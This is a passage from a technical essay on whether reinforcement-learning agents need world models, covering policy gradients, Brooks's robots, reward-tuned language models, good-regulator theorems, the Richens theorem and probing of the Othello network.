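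As Bradtke noted, the proof that Q-learning converges applies to tasks with a finite number of states and a table with a separate number for each state and action. A robot with a camera can't keep such a table, so designers replace it with a neural network. Updating the network's estimate for one image then also changes its estimates for others. Sutton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how far the convergence guarantee extended to such approximations.

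### Adjusting the policy directly

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself. Write π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the robot chooses action a in state s, where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. Once the starting state is fixed, the probability of a whole trip is

p_θ(trip) = Π π_θ(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The first factor in each pair is the robot's choice and the second is the corridor's response. To improve the policy, the robot needs to know how this probability changes with θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ:

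∇ log p_θ(trip) = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The robot can therefore calculate the direction of improvement without knowing how often it slips. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the robot multiplies this sum by the trip's total reward and a small step size, then adds the result to θ.

Suppose the robot at cell 3 moves toward the dock with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and away from it otherwise. θ starts at 0, so the robot is equally likely to go either way. It moves toward the dock, arrives and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.4, θ rises to 0.2 and the probability of making the same choice next time rises to about 0.55.

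Chance can also reward a bad choice. If the robot tries to move away from the dock and slips onto it, the same rule makes moving away more likely. Such mistakes average out only over many trips. To reduce the noise, designers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward the robot receives. Actor-critic methods also learn a second function, the critic, which estimates the long-term value of each action. The policy, or actor, then shifts toward actions with high estimated values.

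Vernade and colleagues combined two feedback methods, an actor-critic learner and direct adaptive control, to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The learner made the high-level decisions, and adaptive controllers made the joints carry them out, even when the joints' properties changed.

### Brooks's layered robots

Brooks's robots were the first prominent attempt to build up intelligence without a central model. He stacked simple behaviours in layers, a design known as the subsumption architecture. The lowest layer of his first robot, Allen, kept it away from obstacles. The second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places it could sense. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower layer kept running, so the robot would still avoid walls if the higher one failed.

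A later robot, Herbert, roamed the offices of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected empty drink cans. Its parts coordinated largely by sensing physical changes rather than by sending each other messages. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, so it did not need a message that the robot had found a can. The hand closed when something broke a beam between the fingers.

Brooks and his students wrote most of these rules by hand and adjusted them after watching the robots. The robots acted without a model but learned little on their own. One exception was Genghis, a six-legged robot that Pattie Maes and Brooks programmed in 1990 to learn to coordinate its legs. Touch sensors on its belly gave negative feedback when it fell, and a trailing wheel gave positive feedback when it moved forward.

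The approach stalled well short of general intelligence. In his 1991 paper, Brooks asked how many layers engineers could add before the interactions between them became unmanageable, and how complex behaviour could become without central representations. The philosopher David Kirsh replied the same year, in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, that some activities depend on things a creature can't currently sense. For example, it may have to anticipate what another agent will do or take precautions against a distant danger.

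One robot from Brooks's own laboratory lends Kirsh some support. Maja Matarić's Toto had to return to places it had visited, so she gave it a map of landmarks. Each landmark on the map was a small process that signalled its neighbour when the robot was heading towards it. The map had no central controller, so it fitted Brooks's architecture, but it did predict which landmark the robot would reach next.

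### Language models tuned by reward

Today's language-model agents are far more general than Herbert, and most of them also lack a separate planner. Their developers train a network to predict text, then tune it with a policy-gradient method. Each token the network writes counts as an action, including those in its written reasoning and in the commands it sends to a computer.

Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. In one common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in each successful attempt with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of those in each failed attempt with a weight of 0.25. Many versions also rescale these weights.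 The algorithm does not have to identify which step fixed the program or predict what would have happened after a different command.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

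ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how agents handle unfamiliar situations. Its game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and what each action does. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These three scores can reasonably be compared across companies. Astra also scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

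### Whose success is it?

Supporters of the model-less route can cite these results as evidence. Nobody gave the agents a transition model or a search procedure, and reward made them much better at acting. The results also suggest that agents of this design can cope with unfamiliar rules, where Brooks's robots were weakest.

Supporters of world models can reply that the reward built on abilities the network had already learned from prediction. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models tuned by reward did better with only a few attempts, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the tuning mostly made the network more likely to choose good solutions that it could already produce.

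That finding may depend on how long the tuning lasts. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reported that much longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve some problems the original model failed however often it tried. But these models also started from a pretrained network. No agent trained from scratch on reward alone has shown similar breadth, so reward should not get all the credit for theirs.

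Both claims can be true. The agents are an engineering success for the model-less design because they don't need a separate model or planner, but much of their knowledge comes from predictive pretraining.

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a victory for his approach. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. The distinction is less clear for an agent that has practised issuing commands and reading the results, though most of its training is still on human writing.

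In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaGo, argue that imitating human data will not take AI much beyond what people already know, and that agents should instead learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They think rewards should come from measurable effects in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated around 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

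Silver and Sutton argue for learning from experience, but their essay doesn't support the view that feedback makes world models unnecessary. They worry that an agent that reasons only in human terms will inherit human errors, and suggest a world model as one way to tie its reasoning to reality. For instance, a health assistant could predict how a user's sleep and heart rate would change if it recommended a gym, and correct the model when the prediction turned out wrong.

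### The cost in experience

A common rule of thumb says that model-based methods learn from less data, while model-less methods perform better in the end because no errors in a model hold them back. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved a version of the first half. They studied systems of the form

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t

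where x_t is a list of n numbers that describes the state, u_t is a list of d control inputs, w_t is random noise, and the matrices A and B are unknown. The controller has to keep the state close to zero.

The model-based method in their comparison estimates A and B by least squares and computes a controller from the estimates. The model-less method is REINFORCE. The table gives the growth in each method's expected extra cost over the best controller after N trials of T steps. The last column uses n = 10, d = 4 and T = 20, and sets the model-based figure to 1.

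| Method | Extra cost grows as | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage baseline | nd²/N | 4 |
| Policy gradient, exact value baseline | Tn²d/N | 200 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | T²n³d/N | 40,000 |

The relative sizes leave out constant factors, so they show how the gap scales but don't predict the result of any particular experiment. The value baseline is the expected reward from a state, and the advantage baseline also accounts for how much better or worse than usual an action is. Tu and Recht gave the learner exact values for both baselines, which it would normally have to estimate, so the policy gradient does better in this comparison than it normally would. They also proved that no method of the kind they considered could improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor.

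The result holds only when the number of trials is very large and the best controller cancels the state at every step. The system is also linear, so the model-based method has the right form of model from the start. If the system were not linear, more data would not remove the error caused by using a linear model, and a model-less method could eventually overtake the model-based one.

The gap can be much larger in other settings. Tu and Recht cite work by Sun and colleagues, who constructed tasks with H steps for which any model-less algorithm, under their definition, needs a number of samples that grows as 2^H, which exceeds a million when H is 20. A model-based algorithm needs a number that grows only as a fixed power of H.

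Model-less agents need more experience than model-based ones, but less computation and memory. For the corridor's three working cells and two directions of movement, Q-learning stores six numbers, one for each combination. A full transition table stores 30, because each combination needs an entry for each of the five cells the robot might reach. A trained policy can also act at once, whereas a planner has to search before each movement. The better design therefore depends partly on whether experience or computation is scarcer. A company with a fast simulator can run millions of failed trials, but one that trains physical robots can't.

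### Which is simpler to represent?

Part of the difference in data may arise because the rules of a task are sometimes simpler than the value of each position. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example that amounts to a puzzle with a row of lamps. Each move flips any two lamps, and the goal is to turn them all off. The transition function is easy to write because it only has to flip the chosen lamps. But to know whether a position has any value, an agent has to know whether the number of lit lamps is even, since an odd number can never reach zero.

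Zhu and colleagues measured complexity by the size of a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Such a circuit needs a modest number of components to compute the puzzle's transitions, but the number needed to compute the values grows exponentially with the number of lamps. The result holds only when the number of layers is fixed, because a circuit with more layers for longer rows can compute the values easily. The researchers also trained small neural networks on five simulated robot tasks, and the networks' relative error was consistently higher for the Q values than for the transitions or rewards.

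*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) extended the comparison to policies. One family of tasks in the paper is built around logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find. The model is simple because it only has to check solutions, while the best policy has to encode them. In a second family, both the model and the best policy are simple, and only the values are hard to represent. Feng and Zhong suggest that the model is generally the easiest to represent, then the policy, then the values.

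A model-based agent wouldn't necessarily find their logic puzzles easier overall. Its model would be simple, but its planner would still have to solve the puzzle before the agent could act, so the difficulty would be in the search instead of the stored policy.

A policy can also be simpler than a model. Suppose the corridor has a window onto a busy street, and the robot's camera can see the traffic. A full model of the camera images would have to predict cars and pedestrians, although the best policy is still to move toward the dock from every cell. Making the street more complicated can make the model arbitrarily complex without changing the policy. The gain rule k′ = gx² has a similar advantage, since it requires no description of the machine beyond the form of one equation. A model-based designer can instead predict only what affects the reward, as MuZero does, but the resulting agent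 is somewhat less flexible.

### Why a new goal is a problem

The corridor policy also shows how little a trained agent may retain about its environment. If moves in both directions slip equally often, moving toward the dock is the best choice for any slip probability below one half, so an engineer who knew only the policy could not tell whether the robot slipped once in a thousand moves or four times in ten. The slip rate would matter if the robot had to carry something fragile to a new destination.

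Q values contain more information, but they mix the transitions with the reward. The value of 0.85 at cell 2 reflects the chance of slipping, the distance to the dock, the discount and the reward for arriving. The robot can't recover these separately from that one number. After a change of destination, it keeps going the wrong way because it still follows the old values. With a step size of 0.1, each unrewarded arrival at the old dock cuts the value of the last move by a tenth, so it takes seven trips to halve that value.

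A model-based robot avoids this delay if its model covers the new destination. Richens and colleagues list transfer to new tasks as one advantage of an explicit model.

In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed a compromise, in which the agent stores how often it can expect to visit each state after each action. When the reward changes, the agent multiplies each state's expected visits by its new reward and adds up the results. This is much faster than learning new Q values from scratch. But the expected visits depend on the agent's old policy. They are also predictions of states, so the agent already has part of a world model.

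The other approach is to make the goal an input and train one policy on many goals. Language-model agents work this way. The user states the goal in the prompt, so the agent can attempt a new task without more training. Its success depends on how well its training on other goals generalizes to the new one.

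## Whether general ability requires a world model

An agent that handles many goals in one environment must rely on something that stays the same across goals, and the transition function is the obvious candidate. Researchers have tried since 1970 to turn this intuition into a theorem. The strongest result so far shows that an observer could work out an approximate transition function from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of long tasks. It does not show that the agent plans with that function, and it guarantees little about rare or irreversible events.

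### Two theorems about control

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* in 1970. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances. They measured steadiness by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

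Suppose a room stays at 20°C if the heater is on in cold weather or off in mild weather. The room drops to 10°C if the heater is off in cold weather, and reaches 30°C if the heater is on in mild weather. The best regulator turns the heater on when it is cold and off when it is mild, which keeps the room at 20°C and so brings the entropy of the room's temperature to zero. The heater's setting then corresponds to the weather, and Conant and Ashby counted this kind of correspondence as a model.

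Their proof relies on the fact that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same situation. It might still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this only makes it more complicated. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always takes the same action in a given situation.

This conclusion is much weaker than the title. Richens and colleagues point out that it only requires the policy to be deterministic, and a deterministic policy can be constant. In a room that stays at 20°C without heating, the best regulator may leave the heater off all year. The heater's setting would reveal nothing about the weather but would still count as a model. So would the corridor robot's rule of moving toward the dock from every cell. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) adds that the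 theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Low entropy is also an odd definition of success, since a robot that always fell down the stairs would have a perfectly predictable outcome.

In 1976 Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved what control engineers call the internal model principle. It applies to a linear controller that has to cancel a disturbance completely, and to go on doing so if the machine's properties change a little. Let x be the difference between a car's speed and the speed the driver set, and suppose that

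x′ = −x + u + d

where u is the controller's push and d is the constant pull of a hill. If the controller pushes in proportion to the error, u = −kx, the error settles at d/(1 + k). A higher gain makes this smaller but never zero. The remedy is to add a quantity z that accumulates the error, so that z′ = x and u = −kx − z. Now z keeps changing until the error is zero, at which point it equals d.

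Once the error is gone, z stays constant, like the pull of the hill. The controller therefore contains a copy of the disturbance's behavior. If the disturbance rose and fell at a fixed frequency, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

This is a real model, and the principle shows that it is necessary. But like Kelvin's tide predictor, it models only an outside influence that the machine can't change, so a planner could not use it to compare possible actions.

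### Coping with a changed environment

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model represents which things influence which.

Suppose a cleaner puts out a warning sign whenever the corridor is wet. A robot that slows down at the sign will do well even if nothing in it distinguishes the sign from the water. But the robot will slow down needlessly if somebody leaves the sign out on a dry day, and go too fast if somebody mops without putting it out. To do well under every such change, its behaviour has to reflect that water, rather than the sign, causes slips.

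The theorem covers only decisions that do not influence the variables the agent has to reason about. A program that labels an X-ray, for example, doesn't change the patient's bones. The theorem therefore doesn't extend to an agent that has to plan a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it will face next.

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover sequences of actions. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, which they note requires strictly less knowledge. If the sign and the water always appear together, a table of transition probabilities is the same whether the water causes the sign or the sign causes the water. The table is enough to plan for any goal in that corridor, but it becomes unreliable when somebody moves the sign.

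### How choices reveal a probability

The goals in the 2025 theorem are sequences of sub-goals. Each sub-goal specifies a state or action that has to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also allow alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that is good at this goal will attempt the repair only if that is not much less likely to work than finding an engineer. An observer can therefore learn something about the environment from the robot's choice, and the proof depends on choices of this kind.

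The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For any goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must see the full state and choose its actions without randomness. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other. This rules out the stairwell, so in the example, for now, a ramp replaces the stairs and the robot can drive on after it reaches the dock.

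An engineer wants to know P, the probability that the robot slips back when it tries to move from cell 3 toward the dock. The true value is 0.1. The engineer can't look inside the robot but can give it goals and watch its first move. Each goal calls for 50 attempts from cell 3, with a return to the cell after each one, and the robot can meet it in either of two ways:

- make its first move toward the dock, and then slip at most k times in the 50 attempts
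- make its first move away from the dock, and then slip more than k times

The robot's first move commits it to one of the two bets, so the engineer doesn't need it to carry out the 50 attempts. The chance of more than 4 slips is 0.57, and the chance of more than 5 is 0.38. The best possible robot therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 4 or lower, and on "at most k" when k is 5 or higher. The engineer raises k until the bet changes, which happens at 5, and estimates P as 5/50, or 0.1. The engineer could recover the whole transition function by repeating this for every state, action and next state.

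A weaker robot may change its bet at a different k, because δ allows it to take the worse bet when the two chances are close. However, the value at which it changes can't be far from the expected number of slips. With δ = 0.1, the probability of at least that many slips and the probability of at most that many must both be 0.47 or higher. A standard inequality then limits the error in the estimate P̂:

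|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt has two sub-goals, and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts make a depth of 101. The table gives the bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1.

| True probability P | Largest possible error | Error relative to P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 150% |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 470% |

The bound shrinks as n grows, even for a poor agent. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent would need a depth of 901 to give the same error of 0.045 when P = 0.1. Competence over very long tasks therefore implies an accurate model, even if the agent usually fails.

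The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, the chance of no slips in 50 attempts is 95%, so the robot bets on "at most k" from the start and the engineer estimates P as zero. Even the best possible robot would make the same choices for any P up to about 0.014, so the engineer could not tell an event that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that is ten times as common or one that never happens. To make the largest possible error as small as P, the robot would have to be competent at goals more than 2,200 sub-goals deep. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with any real limits need not learn every low-probability transition. This is a serious gap for safety because many of the accidents that engineers most want to predict are rare.

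### Agents that only care about the next step

The bound gives no information when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues studied that case separately. They call an agent myopic if it is competent only at goals that its next action settles. They proved that even if such an agent is perfect at these goals, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability.

The corridor robot's two gears show why. If the goal is to be at the dock after one move from cell 3, a perfect robot chooses standard gear. An observer can infer from this choice that standard gear slips no more often than low gear, but the slip rates could be 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.7 and 0.8. The observer can learn the slip rate itself from the longer bets, because they compare the number of slips with a fixed count, such as 5 in 50.

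### The experiment and the title

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and then inferred the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The table shows the average error.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
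|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly improved the estimates for the least experienced agents. These agents had tried each combination of state and action only about five times on average, so they probably had little more knowledge to reveal. None of the agents met the theorem's conditions, because all of them failed completely at some goals, but the method still gave good estimates when an agent did well on average.

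However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a table of transitions and planned with it, and the researchers then recovered an approximation of that table from the agent's behaviour. The experiment is a fair test of the recovery method, but it is not evidence that model-less agents acquire models, which was the question that prompted the work.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*. The published version replaced "need" with "contain", which fits the proof better. "Need" suggests that the agent relies on the model to act, but the theorem shows only that the policy carries the information. A lookup table that listed the best first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem without making any predictions.

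### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that an agent acts without randomness and fully observes its environment. These conditions are unrealistic for many agents, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and robots rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026) removed both conditions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

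If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate δ must be below one half. A robot that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would win at least half as often as the best possible robot, whatever the slip rate was, so it could meet a standard of δ = 0.5 without any information about the corridor. Below one half, the robot has to favour the better bet whenever the two chances are far enough apart, and the engineer looks for the point where its preference changes. The estimate is less precise than for a robot that doesn't choose at random. For P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the largest possible error is about 0.085 instead of 0.045.

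Cifuentes reaches a stranger conclusion about hidden states, that a competent robot must have information about a corridor it can't see. Suppose a cloth covers the robot's camera. The robot can still complete the 50 attempts by moving at random, since it will eventually try to move toward the dock from cell 3 often enough. Only the first move, which fixes the bet, requires knowledge. Cifuentes adds that the robot could achieve its goal without any sign that it had.

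This works only because the goals refer to the true cells and not to what the robot observes. If every cell looked the same and the goals referred only to appearances, a perfect robot would need no information about the transitions. The proof also gives the robot no deadline. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if delay were penalized, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. So the extension is sound, but it doesn't show what a robot with an ordinary camera and a time limit has to learn.

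Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Each of the engineer's 50-attempt goals covers every possible order of slips and advances, about a quadrillion sequences. The engineer can instead ask the robot to choose between just two sequences, slipping on a single attempt or making a number of clean advances in a row. The chance of 21 clean advances is 0.109, so the best possible robot prefers that to a slip. The chance of 22 is 0.098, so it prefers the slip. Those two choices place P between 0.099 and 0.103.

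### An agent with one goal

All of these results concern agents that can pursue many goals. For an agent trained on a single reward, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out exactly how much its policy reveals. Like Cifuentes, they work at Dovetail Research. If the policy is the best possible for that reward, the amount of information it carries about the environment is

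(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full description of the transitions would take 1,900 separate probabilities. Even one bit for each of these would require the best policies for at least 41 different rewards.

The proof treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Ties between policies are improbable enough to ignore, so each environment has one best policy. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state of an environment creates a new environment, whose best policy is the old one with those two actions swapped in that state. Harwood and colleagues match up environments this way to show that every policy is best in an equal share of them. With 5 actions in each of 20 states there are 5²⁰ policies, so learning which one is best rules out all but one part in 5²⁰ of the possible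 environments.

The figure is the same for any non-constant reward that depends on the state, and for nearly any time horizon. The policy must be deterministic and depend only on the current state, which the agent must fully observe. Harwood and colleagues leave slightly suboptimal policies for future work.

How much we can learn from a policy depends heavily on the starting assumption. An engineer who already knows the corridor's layout and sees that the policy is to head for the dock learns only that slips happen less than half the time. In practice, we may learn even less from a policy with a single goal than the formula suggests.

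This result makes the claim about general agents more precise. An agent with one goal needs little more than the right action in each state, but an agent that must succeed at many different goals needs a policy that contains more detailed knowledge.

### Objections to the 2025 theorem

Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural. Nobody would ask a delivery robot to slip at most 5 times in 50 attempts. A bet on the number of slips is close to a direct question about the slip rate, so it isn't surprising that the policy of a robot that always bets well contains that rate. On this view, the definition of a general agent already includes the knowledge that the theorem shows the agent has.

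Richens and colleagues reply that the proof uses only a small subset of the goals, and that many other sets of tasks would probably work as well. Judging by the maintenance robot example, they seem partly right, because ordinary work involves many choices between uncertain options. But an agent can get most of these choices right with rough estimates. Everyday competence therefore probably implies a rough model, rather than the precise one that the theorem derives from an unusually demanding kind of competence.

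The engineer has to know δ before relying on the estimate, which is difficult in practice. δ compares the robot with the best possible one, and working out what that robot could do generally requires the transition function. Success rates help a little. A robot that wins 95% of its bets has a δ of at most 0.05, since no robot can win more than all of them. But near the point where the choice changes, even the best robot wins only about 60% of the time, so the engineer could conclude only that δ is below about 0.4, even if the robot always chose correctly. To measure the success rate, the engineer would also have to watch the robot make many sets of 50 attempts, and could count the slips directly instead.

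The engineer can avoid this problem by recovering the robot's own model, whether or not it is accurate. Richens and colleagues also prove that the same procedure does this if the robot acts almost optimally according to that model. This might be more useful for safety, because it would show the assumptions behind the robot's decisions. However, the proof assumes that the robot has a model and acts consistently on it.

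The requirement that every state be reachable from every other is a more serious limit for safety. If the stairwell is put back, the engineer can't use the procedure to learn how likely a fall is, because it relies on repeated attempts and the robot can't return from the bottom of the stairs to try again. The same is true of other irreversible events, such as a chemical spill, the deletion of an archive or a death. The limit may not be fundamental, because an agent's choice between a bet on one irreversible event and a bet on a series of repeatable ones would reveal something about how likely the irreversible event was. But the published theorem gives no guarantee for such events, which are the ones a safety engineer would most want to model reliably.

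The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change. If a model is recovered from a robot's policy on a dry floor, the proof does not guarantee that the policy also contains the slip rate for a wet floor.

### Whether the model belongs to the agent

Virgo and colleagues raise a more philosophical doubt. They prove a good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model in their theorem comes partly from the observer.

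They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of combined states of the agent and its environment, all of them acceptable, that the system never leaves if it starts there. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The system cycles through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

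When the heater is on, an observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when the heater is off, that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change correctly with each new sensor reading. If the heater is on and the sensor reads 21, the heater switches off, and the new belief, 20 or 21, includes the measured temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can find a consistent interpretation of this kind.

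But the thermostat makes no forecast. The rule that a heated room gets warmer is part of the observer's description, and the thermostat has only two settings. A doorstop is even simpler. It has one state, so the only belief an observer can attribute to it, that the door is somewhere it ought to be, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. Because the model can be trivial, they don't think their theorem supports Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should always begin a regulator by building a model.

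This doubt may not carry over to the 2025 theorem. The engineer in the corridor can't choose a convenient interpretation, because the same procedure works for every competent agent and the result has to match the true slip rate. Richens and colleagues draw a similar contrast with older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, that fit beliefs and desires to an agent's choices. An observer might fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but this would not show that the agent had learned anything.

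Some of the doubt remains, because the procedure includes arithmetic that the engineer does and the robot may not. That arithmetic turns a long list of choices into a probability, and the theorem doesn't require any part of the robot to represent that probability. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it computes with a world model.

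### What remains of Brooks's thesis

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. They say it leaves no model-free path to general agents and removes a key motivation for seeking one, since the agent has to learn a model either way. In their view, training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it works in.

If the conditions hold, the point about knowledge is right. An agent that chooses well among long, unfamiliar tasks must have absorbed information about how likely its actions are to have different results, whatever its design. With the constant sensing that Brooks relied on, a robot can detect which cell it is in, but not how often it would slip if it moved.

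The case against building agents without models is weaker. Designers have other reasons to leave out a separate model and planner, such as faster decisions. The theorem applies equally to model-based and model-less agents, so it can't show that either design is better. If feedback alone produces a policy that contains the necessary information, the designer gets the model without building it. An agent could satisfy the theorem without the explicit, central model that Brooks opposed.

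His own robots are consistent with these results. Herbert had one job, and its behaviours mostly responded to what its sensors detected at that moment. The theorem about myopic agents and the formula for a single reward both suggest that a robot like this can do its work with very little knowledge of how its environment behaves.

The theorem also applies only to agents that can succeed without practice on the particular goal. A robot that bets on at most 5 slips can't change its bet after the tenth slip. Many real tasks allow practice. A model-less robot with a new destination may go the wrong way for several trips, adjust to the feedback and then perform well from then on. Its early failures would count against it under the definition of a general agent, but its owner might not mind. Brooks's approach is therefore most plausible where mistakes do little harm and the agent can try again.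 Where a single mistake could leave the agent unable to try again, it needs the relevant knowledge in advance. But the reachability condition fails in those cases, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a capable agent has that knowledge.

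## World models found inside agents that were built without one

An agent's choices can determine a transition function even if no part of the agent computes with one. To find out whether a trained network computes with one, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They have found board positions, future moves and part of a transition function in networks that nobody designed to hold them. They have also found networks that predict well using an incoherent map, and a network that computes the right move but plays a different one.

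### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact from a network's activations. Suppose a neural network controls the corridor robot and produces a list of activations, h, for each camera image. A linear probe for the robot's position has a list of weights, w_k, for each cell k. It multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds the results to get a score:

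l_k = w_k · h

The probe outputs the cell with the highest score. Researchers fit its weights on images whose cell they know, then test it on new images.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. This may mean little, because the camera image contained it too, and a powerful enough probe could work out the cell by itself. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and compare its accuracy with the original probe's. Even a large difference doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, the activations of a robot passing a window may reveal that a bus is outside, although the bus has no effect on where the robot goes.

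Researchers change a representation to test whether the network uses it. Suppose the robot takes its destination as an input, and is at cell 1 on its way to cell 2. An engineer subtracts w₁ from the activations and adds w₃, so that the probe's output is now cell 3. If the network's moves depend on this representation, the robot should turn round.

If changing the representation doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the result is ambiguous. A robot on its way to the dock should make the same move from cell 1 as from cell 3, so switching its represented position between them wouldn't change its behaviour even if it depended on that representation. A change in behaviour can also mislead, because any large disturbance may disrupt a network. Researchers check for this by making random changes of the same size.

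Even a clean result may concern only the present state, which isn't enough to count as a world model.

### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs and turn them over. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then chose one of the four possible openings, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new model. This model still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have memorised the test games.

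When classifying each square of the board as black, white or empty, linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, which was not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that the probe's output changed for one disc, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Altering the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model wasn't simply recalling similar positions.

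The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers. In one example, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer flipped it back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the layers work on the board as if on shared scratch paper, each adding to it and reading from it.

The linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches category after every move, so a linear probe for "black" can't track it. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked, and so did simple linear changes to the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is missing. *Linear Latent World Models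 in Simple Transformers* (2023) found similar effects in a model with only four layers and one attention head per layer, where the original had eight of each.

To keep its board correct, the model has to compute which discs each recorded move flipped. In that sense it has learned a rule for how the state changes. But these experiments don't show it applying the rule to moves nobody has made yet, as a planner would.

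### Planning in Sokoban

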